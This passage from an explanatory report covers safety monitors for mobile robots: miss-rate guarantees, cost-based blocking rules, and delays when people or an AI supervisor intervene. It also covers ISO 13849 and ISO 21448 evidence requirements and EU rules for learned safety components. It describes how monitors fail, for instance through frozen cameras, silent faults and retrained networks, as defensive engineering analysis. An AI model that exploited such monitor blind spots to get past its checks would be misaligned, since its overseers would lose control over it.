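TV is the total variation distance between the distribution of conditions at the first fault in the recordings and the distribution in use. It is zero if the surroundings have not changed and the designers recorded the runs with the same planner that the robot now uses. In the example with 99 faults, the guarantee is then 95 percent.

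The test of the whole system used a simulated aircraft that had to stay within 6 metres of a runway's centreline. A neural network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position and heading from a camera. In 20 runs without a fallback, rain began after 20 seconds, and the aircraft left the runway every time.

Sinha and colleagues calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more, in varying weather. The anomaly score came from a second network that compressed and reconstructed each image, which it did badly for unfamiliar scenes. The error bound was 7 degrees in heading and 1.3 metres in position. The fallback was to brake, which needed only the speed sensor.

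The miss rate stayed below its guaranteed limit at every setting tested. False alarms were close to zero even with the limit at 5 percent. With the limit at 10 percent, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80 percent of those that braked would otherwise have failed. The rest braked unnecessarily, because a large estimation error does not always lead to an accident.

The guarantee assumes that the fallback's sensors are always accurate, so a fault that affected both the camera and the speed sensor would invalidate it. This score might also fail to detect a frozen camera, since an old image of a clear runway is easy to reconstruct. The calibration would cover that fault only if the recordings included it. The method also cannot return to normal operation after an alarm.

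### What doubt costs

A monitor that knows the probability of a catastrophe still needs a rule for when to block. Let p be the probability that the proposed action is catastrophic, C the cost of a catastrophe and B the cost of a block. Allowing the action has an expected cost of pC, so the monitor should block it if

pC > B, or equivalently p > B/C

If a fall is as bad as 1,000 blocked actions, the monitor should block any action with more than a 0.1 percent chance of causing a fall.

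The table applies this rule to a single reading from the range sensor, assuming every distance was equally likely before the reading. The third column accounts for only the sensor's usual noise. The last column adds a 1 in 10,000 chance, whatever the reading, that a silent fault is hiding an edge less than 20 cm away.

| Cost of a fall, in blocks | Highest acceptable chance of a fall | Drives forward above, noise only | Drives forward above, with silent faults |
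|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 26.4 cm | 26.4 cm |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 35.5 cm | 35.6 cm |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 43.8 cm | Never |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 50.0 cm | Never |

When noise is the only sensor problem, a very high penalty for falling does little harm, because larger errors quickly become extremely rare. But the chance of a silent fault is the same at every reading. Once the penalty for a fall exceeds 10,000 blocks, that chance alone keeps the robot from ever driving forward. If "must not happen even once" means an infinite penalty, any possibility of a fall blocks an action. The support-based shield works this way, which is why it got stuck so often.

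A lower cost lets the robot move, but the designers then have to accept some falls, because small risks add up over many actions.

More information is a better remedy. Suppose the designers value a fall at a million blocks and add a second range sensor with the same fault rate. If the faults are independent, both sensors miss the edge only once in 100 million times, and the robot can drive again. If 10 percent of the faults affect both sensors, both miss it about once in 100,000 times, which is still too often.

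The designers can also make the catastrophe less serious. A gate at the top of the stairs would turn most falls into bumps, each perhaps as bad as losing ten blocks, and the robot could then drive with almost any sensor.

### Asking a person

A robot usually needs to be somewhere safe before it asks for help. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) describes a robot that tightens bolts and an operator who takes over when its bolt driver fails. Across 20 trials, the operator took manual control 3 to 10 seconds after the robot stopped. If the staircase robot kept driving for that long, it would travel 1.5 to 5 metres, and the landing is only 3 metres long.

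People who have to notice the danger themselves can be slower still. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) had people supervise a learning program in a driving simulator. Supervisors sometimes saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the program would recover, and sometimes took control too late to prevent a crash. Zhu and colleagues also expect supervisors to become less attentive as a robot improves, but they built this into their method without measuring it. The estimates for Pong suggest that rare dangers make the supervisor's job harder.

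People may also be watching for the wrong thing. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot as it learned three manipulation tasks. The robot's latest action was about as good, on average, when people intervened as when they did not. The difference was in its recent progress, which the study measured as

V(current state) − V(state k steps earlier)

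Here V estimates the future reward a well-trained robot would earn from a state. People tended to step in when this difference was small or negative, meaning the robot had stopped making progress or was losing it. A robot driving steadily towards a staircase may seem to be making good progress until its last action. However, the participants were helping a robot learn, and people told to guard against a fall might watch more closely.

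Experience does not necessarily make supervisors quicker to intervene. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore tunnels and help it when it got into trouble. Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users, who gave the robot more time to solve the problem itself. Only five participants were experienced. Waiting does little harm when a robot is merely stuck, but it could lead to a serious fall if the robot is beside a staircase.

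### Learning from late corrections

Robots also learn less from late interventions. If a person takes over just before a car hits a tree, the program learns how to avoid the tree but not how to stay on the road. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated humanoid, with an automated expert in place of a person. They trained it on equal numbers of corrections with either short or long delays. With long delays, its average reward was 3,343, compared with 4,165 with short delays, and its attempts ended early about three times as often.

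The proposed remedy is to have the supervisor grade how late each intervention was, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash the supervisor could not prevent. The program then learns both to copy the correction and to avoid the behaviour that led to the intervention. On a simulated motorway, 34 percent of its runs ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85 percent for a program that only copied corrections. With less accurate grades, the figure was 58 percent.

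Another approach is to show people what the robot is about to do. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the operator of a real robot arm a headset that drew the next 1.5 seconds of the arm's planned path in the workspace. The operator could take over by holding a trigger, and the policy then learned to favor the corrections over its own rejected plans. Across four tasks, one type of policy had an average success rate of 70.3 percent with this method, compared with 44.0 percent with ordinary corrections and training.

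The preview was only part of the reason. When the policy simply copied the corrections, those made with a preview helped on two tasks, made no difference on one and did worse on another. The study measured how well the robot learned, so it does not show how many accidents a preview would prevent.

The moment of takeover has its own risks. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, cites evidence that a mismatch between the operator's pose and the robot's can make the robot jump. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) avoids this for a robot hand that an operator controls with a glove:

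command = robot's pose at takeover + change in the glove's pose since takeover

If a robot finger is bent by 40 degrees and the operator's by 10, the first command is still 40 degrees. When the operator bends their finger to 15 degrees, the command becomes 45.

An AI model could take over some of this supervision. In *Body and Soul* (2026), a model called Astra watched a robot policy and could give it instructions or take control. Astra rescued 11 of the 29 attempts that the policy alone had failed by making a wrong decision, and 24 of the 50 it had failed by carrying out an action badly. But the robot also failed 11 tasks that it had completed without supervision, and Astra intervened in all of them. In three, Astra missed when it tried to grasp an object, and the takeover software then kept the gripper closed. Some of these 11 tasks might have failed on a second attempt even without Astra.

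### When the person sees the same faulty picture

The two-point bound applies to people too, so a person watching a frozen camera image can do no better than the monitor. A remote operator therefore needs an independent view, such as a camera on the far wall, or at least a clock in the image that shows when the image has stopped updating.

A working video feed can also lag. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people driving a mobile robot remotely slowed down significantly when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds, and they performed worse with longer delays. At half a metre per second, a delay of 300 milliseconds puts the staircase robot 15 cm closer to the edge than it appears to the operator.

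Remote operators can cause accidents themselves. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla filed a crash report formally classified as a remote-operator collision.

A person can also give the wrong answer even when the robot has acted correctly. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

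A robot can guard against such mistakes by treating a person's answer as another uncertain reading. Suppose the monitor on the landing estimates a 50 percent chance that driving forward would be catastrophic, and the person the robot asks is wrong 5 percent of the time. If the person says it is safe, the chance of a catastrophe falls to 5 percent. That is still 50 times too high if a fall cancels out the value of 1,000 blocks, so the robot should stay where it is until it has better evidence.

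The Austin case was one of several. According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), Waymo said in November 2025 that it had finished updating its software to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses. Most of the incidents in the latest reports happened after that, and on 6 November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update had worked.

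## How much evidence safety standards require

Industrial safety standards require evidence before a machine starts work, which is meant to prevent surprises like Waymo's. ISO 13849, a widely used standard for the parts of a control system that protect people, treats everything from the sensor to the machine's response as one safety function. For the robot on the landing, that function includes the range sensor, the monitor's computer and the brakes, and the robot is protected only while all three work.

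### A permitted rate of dangerous failure

BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines a failure as dangerous if it prevents the safety function from operating when required or makes it less likely to operate. A range sensor frozen at 50 cm has failed dangerously. If a sensor dies and this makes the monitor block every movement, the failure is not dangerous because it only wastes time.

Designers estimate the risk from how badly someone could be hurt and how likely that is. This estimate determines the required performance level, from a to e, and each level permits a certain rate of dangerous failures. The table uses the rates listed by IDEC, a maker of industrial controls. The last column shows how long a test would have to run without failures to prove the level.

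| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 1 million |
| d | 1 in ten million to 1 in a million | 3 million |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in ten million | 30 million |

The total rate of dangerous failures is the sum of the rates for each part. If the sensor fails dangerously six times in ten million hours, the computer once and the brakes twice, the total is nine, which is just inside level d. A sensor that fails dangerously twenty times in ten million hours rules out level d, however reliable the other parts are.

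Even at level d, a robot has a dangerous failure once in 114 to 1,140 years of continuous running, so a fleet of 1,000 would have between one and nine a year. Most of these need not cause an accident, because an accident also requires the robot to propose a catastrophic action before someone notices the failure. The levels concern injuries to people, so ISO 13849 would require little if nobody could ever be on the stairs, even though a fall would wreck the robot.

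### Redundancy and self-tests

ISO 13849 sorts safety functions into five categories by their structure. Categories B and 1 have a single channel, and category 1 uses components with a good record. Category 2 adds regular automatic tests. Categories 3 and 4 have redundant channels, so one fault does not remove the protection.

The quality of the self-tests is called diagnostic coverage:

diagnostic coverage = rate of dangerous failures that the tests detect / rate of all dangerous failures

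IEEE's *Safety of Machinery* (2023), a presentation on the standard, gives more than 99 percent as the figure for category 4.

Redundancy and self-tests work much better together than apart. Suppose a range sensor fails dangerously five times in a million hours. A failure that the tests detect stops the robot at once, and one that they miss stays hidden for the robot's 20 years of continuous work. With two sensors, the monitor blocks an action if either reading is too short. If the sensors fail independently, the rates are:

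| Arrangement | Dangerous failures per hour | Level with that rate |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, no self-tests | 5 in a million | b |
| One sensor, 90 percent coverage | 5 in ten million | d |
| Two sensors, no self-tests | About 2 in a million | c |
| Two sensors, 90 percent coverage | About 4 in 100 million | e |

A second sensor without self-tests helps little, because nobody notices when the first one fails. The last row is optimistic. If 2 percent of failures had a common cause that disabled both sensors undetected, the rate would rise to about 1.4 in ten million, which is level d. The standard also limits which levels each category can reach, so a low calculated rate is not enough on its own.

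Engineers calculate coverage using only the failures they thought to include. The fault monitoring on flight 888T gave no warning when two angle-of-attack vanes froze at plausible angles.

### Three million hours

The hours in the first table come from a simple calculation. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate r, the probability of seeing none in n hours is

e^(−rn)

A robot with a constant failure rate of r per hour has about a 5 percent chance of running for n hours without a failure when r = 3/n. The chance is smaller at any higher rate, so n failure-free hours put the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the rate at 3/n. Showing a rate of at most one failure per million hours therefore takes three million failure-free hours, which is 342 years for one robot or 125 days for 1,000 robots running continuously.

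Robots that are ten times safer than required can still fail such a test. With a true rate of one dangerous failure per ten million hours, they would have a 26 percent chance of at least one in three million hours. A single failure raises the required test time to about 4.7 million hours. The test conditions must also be representative. A fleet of 1,000 robots could accumulate three million hours by running continuously for 125 days, but if those days were all in summer, the robots would not be tested in low winter sun.

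Engineers therefore usually calculate the rate. Manufacturers test components in large numbers and publish a mean time to dangerous failure for each, and designers combine these figures with the category and the diagnostic coverage. This works for relays and brakes, which wear out at fairly predictable rates, but software does not wear out. A programming mistake is there from the start and has the same effect whenever the same inputs recur, so ISO 13849 sets rules for how engineers specify, write and test safety software.

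Failure-free hours count only for the version of the monitor that ran. When engineers replace a brake, their evidence about the sensor still stands, but retraining can alter every weight in a neural network, and the new version may misread an image that the old one handled. More data does not guarantee an improvement; in the SAFECAST experiments, adding altered runs to the calibration data made one monitor worse at detecting failures. If engineers retrain a monitor every month, they would need about 4,100 robots running day and night without a dangerous failure to prove a rate of one failure per million hours before the next version arrives.

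Replaying old recordings through the new version can reveal some new mistakes with little effort. But if the old version ran for three million hours without a dangerous failure, the recordings contain few of the situations that matter most. Keeping the monitor unchanged does not fully preserve the evidence either if the robot it supervises keeps learning. Terrosi and colleagues found with their simulated car that when a controller improves, the mistakes it still makes can be the ones its monitor is worst at catching.

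### A laser scanner and a learned camera monitor

A safety-rated laser scanner sweeps a beam through a flat plane and stops the machine if anything enters a set area. It regularly checks its measurements against a known reference and checks its window for dirt. If a check fails, it switches off its output, which also stops the machine. Its designers can list nearly all the ways its parts could fail and calculate how often the checks would miss a failure.

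However, the scanner can't distinguish a person from a cardboard box, so it stops the robot for either, and it misses a shelf that sticks out above its scanning plane. If it were mounted level on the staircase robot, its beam would pass over the stairs and it would register free space. Engineers would have to point it at the floor ahead and make the robot stop whenever the scanner no longer detected the floor.

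A learned camera monitor could recognise the edge, an open stair gate or a person half hidden behind a door. Its self-tests can detect a black or frozen image, but they cannot detect when the network misinterprets a sharp, current image, because they have no correct answer to compare its output with. Diagnostic coverage for hardware faults therefore leaves out what may be the monitor's most common dangerous error.

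Calibration cannot easily fill this gap. If the robot proposes one catastrophic action an hour, the monitor must miss no more than one in a million of them to let through only one every million hours. The conformal method for limiting misses would then require 999,999 recorded failures, and would still assume that future conditions matched the recordings.

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose learned emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. A scanner would have stopped the forklift without recognising the colleague, because it only needs to detect something in its area, but it would also have stopped for any box there.

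### Hazards without a fault

The car industry covers faults in ISO 26262 and limitations of healthy sensors, such as susceptibility to glare, in ISO 21448, because most remedies for faults do nothing about limitations. Replacing a sensor dazzled by glare with an identical one doesn't help, and the same glare may also dazzle an identical backup. The danger depends on the robot's surroundings as well as the sensor. If the staircase robot heads for the edge once a day while sunlight makes its range sensor read 120 cm, the monitor misses one catastrophic action every 24 hours. That is about 40,000 times the highest rate that level d permits, even though the sensor itself might easily meet level d.

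Under ISO 21448, developers look for the conditions that trigger such errors, then improve the system's design or restrict where people may use it. A window blind on the landing might be enough. Developers must also look for dangerous situations nobody has thought of and show that the remaining risk is acceptably low. The standard covers road vehicles and not the staircase robot, but the same distinction applies to both.

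### Robot arms and robots that must balance

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, required performance level d and category 3 for safety functions in general. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the current edition (ISO, 2025) gives each function its own default: level c for an emergency stop, and level d for a protective stop or for keeping the robot below 250 millimetres a second. Designers may choose another level if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment. Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard usually need only level b.

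Designers also have more ways to show that a robot meets the minimum. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* lists one based on a related standard, IEC 62061, with a limit of 4.43 dangerous failures in ten million hours, less than half the highest rate in level d.

ISO 10218 would not cover the staircase robot because, as BSI points out, it does not address the risks of moving around. ISO has a working draft for industrial mobile robots, but it covers only workplaces closed to the public.

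Robots that must balance need separate rules because they often have to keep operating after a fault (fail-operational). ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for legged and wheeled robots that could become unstable without power, and has circulated a committee draft for consultation. The standard covers industrial sites where the public has restricted access or none, and excludes robots that a person steers the whole time. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* gives July 2025 as the start of a three-year timetable, which suggests publication around mid-2028.

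### European rules for safety components that learn

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It forbids changes to a machine's settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes while learning. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Its safety software must also allow data on safety decisions to be recorded, and the manufacturer keeps this data for a year.

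The regulation also requires that a fault in the hardware or logic not lead to a hazardous situation. Taken literally, this rules out even the rare dangerous failures that level e permits. But where the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet, a general clause requires designers only to come as close as they can. Machines built for temporary research use in laboratories are exempt, so many experiments with learning robots fall outside the regulation.

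The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside assessment for a safety component with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. A laser scanner is on a separate list, for devices that detect people, and its manufacturer can assess it internally by following suitable harmonised standards, which the EU accepts as evidence of compliance.

Under the European Union's rules, a change to a robot requires a new assessment only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and it requires significant new protective measures. Planned updates belong in the original risk assessment. A manufacturer that planned for monthly retraining might therefore need no new assessment each month, even though the count of failure-free hours would restart after each update.

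On 27 July 2026, an amending law took machinery out of the main high-risk regime of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the aim as avoiding two overlapping sets of rules. Under the text reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

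Ståhl and Romani, writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, object that workers will lack AI-specific protection until then. But the timetable in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) shows that the AI Act's own rules for AI in regulated products start on the same day, so moving the rules will not in itself delay them if the Commission meets its deadline. The unions' doubts about the content of the new rules are harder to answer, because the Commission has not yet adopted those rules.

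Another concern is that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. The current definition, as given in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

Manufacturers may rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act. Only one had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management, so it does not specify how often a camera monitor may miss a person.

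### Can anyone certify a learned monitor?

The EU's requirement for an outside assessment depends on an assessor being able to approve a learned safety component. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that existing methods do not fully support such approval, because ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 call for behaviour that is "defined, traceable, and repeatable" and the tools for checking learned systems are still immature.

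Once training has ended, the network is fixed and can be set up to give the same output for the same image every time. Defining the right behaviour is harder. An engineer can specify that a scanner must stop the robot when an object enters its area, but nobody can list every image that shows a person.

People also disagree about which monitors need the outside assessment, because the regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale. In a second article, Intertek (2025) argues for a broad reading that includes networks whose training ended before sale, because their behaviour still came from learning. That reading would cover almost every learned monitor. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems, so it would gain from the broad reading. The regulation's instructions on risk assessment fit the narrow reading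 better, because they refer to hazards that arise during a machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour.

The Commission's official guide may settle the question, although it will not be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that experts approved the first four chapters on 5 November 2026. The editorial group had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions.

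Designers can avoid part of the problem by giving the learned monitor no credit in the safety calculation. A scanner and the brakes provide the required safety level, and the learned monitor can only block additional actions. Its misses then don't change the calculated failure rate, and its false blocks only delay the robot, provided that stopping is safe. On the landing, a scanner pointed at the floor could provide level d protection against the edge, while the learned monitor used a camera to detect people on the stairs below. The robot would have a calculated failure rate for the edge protection but none for the detection of people.
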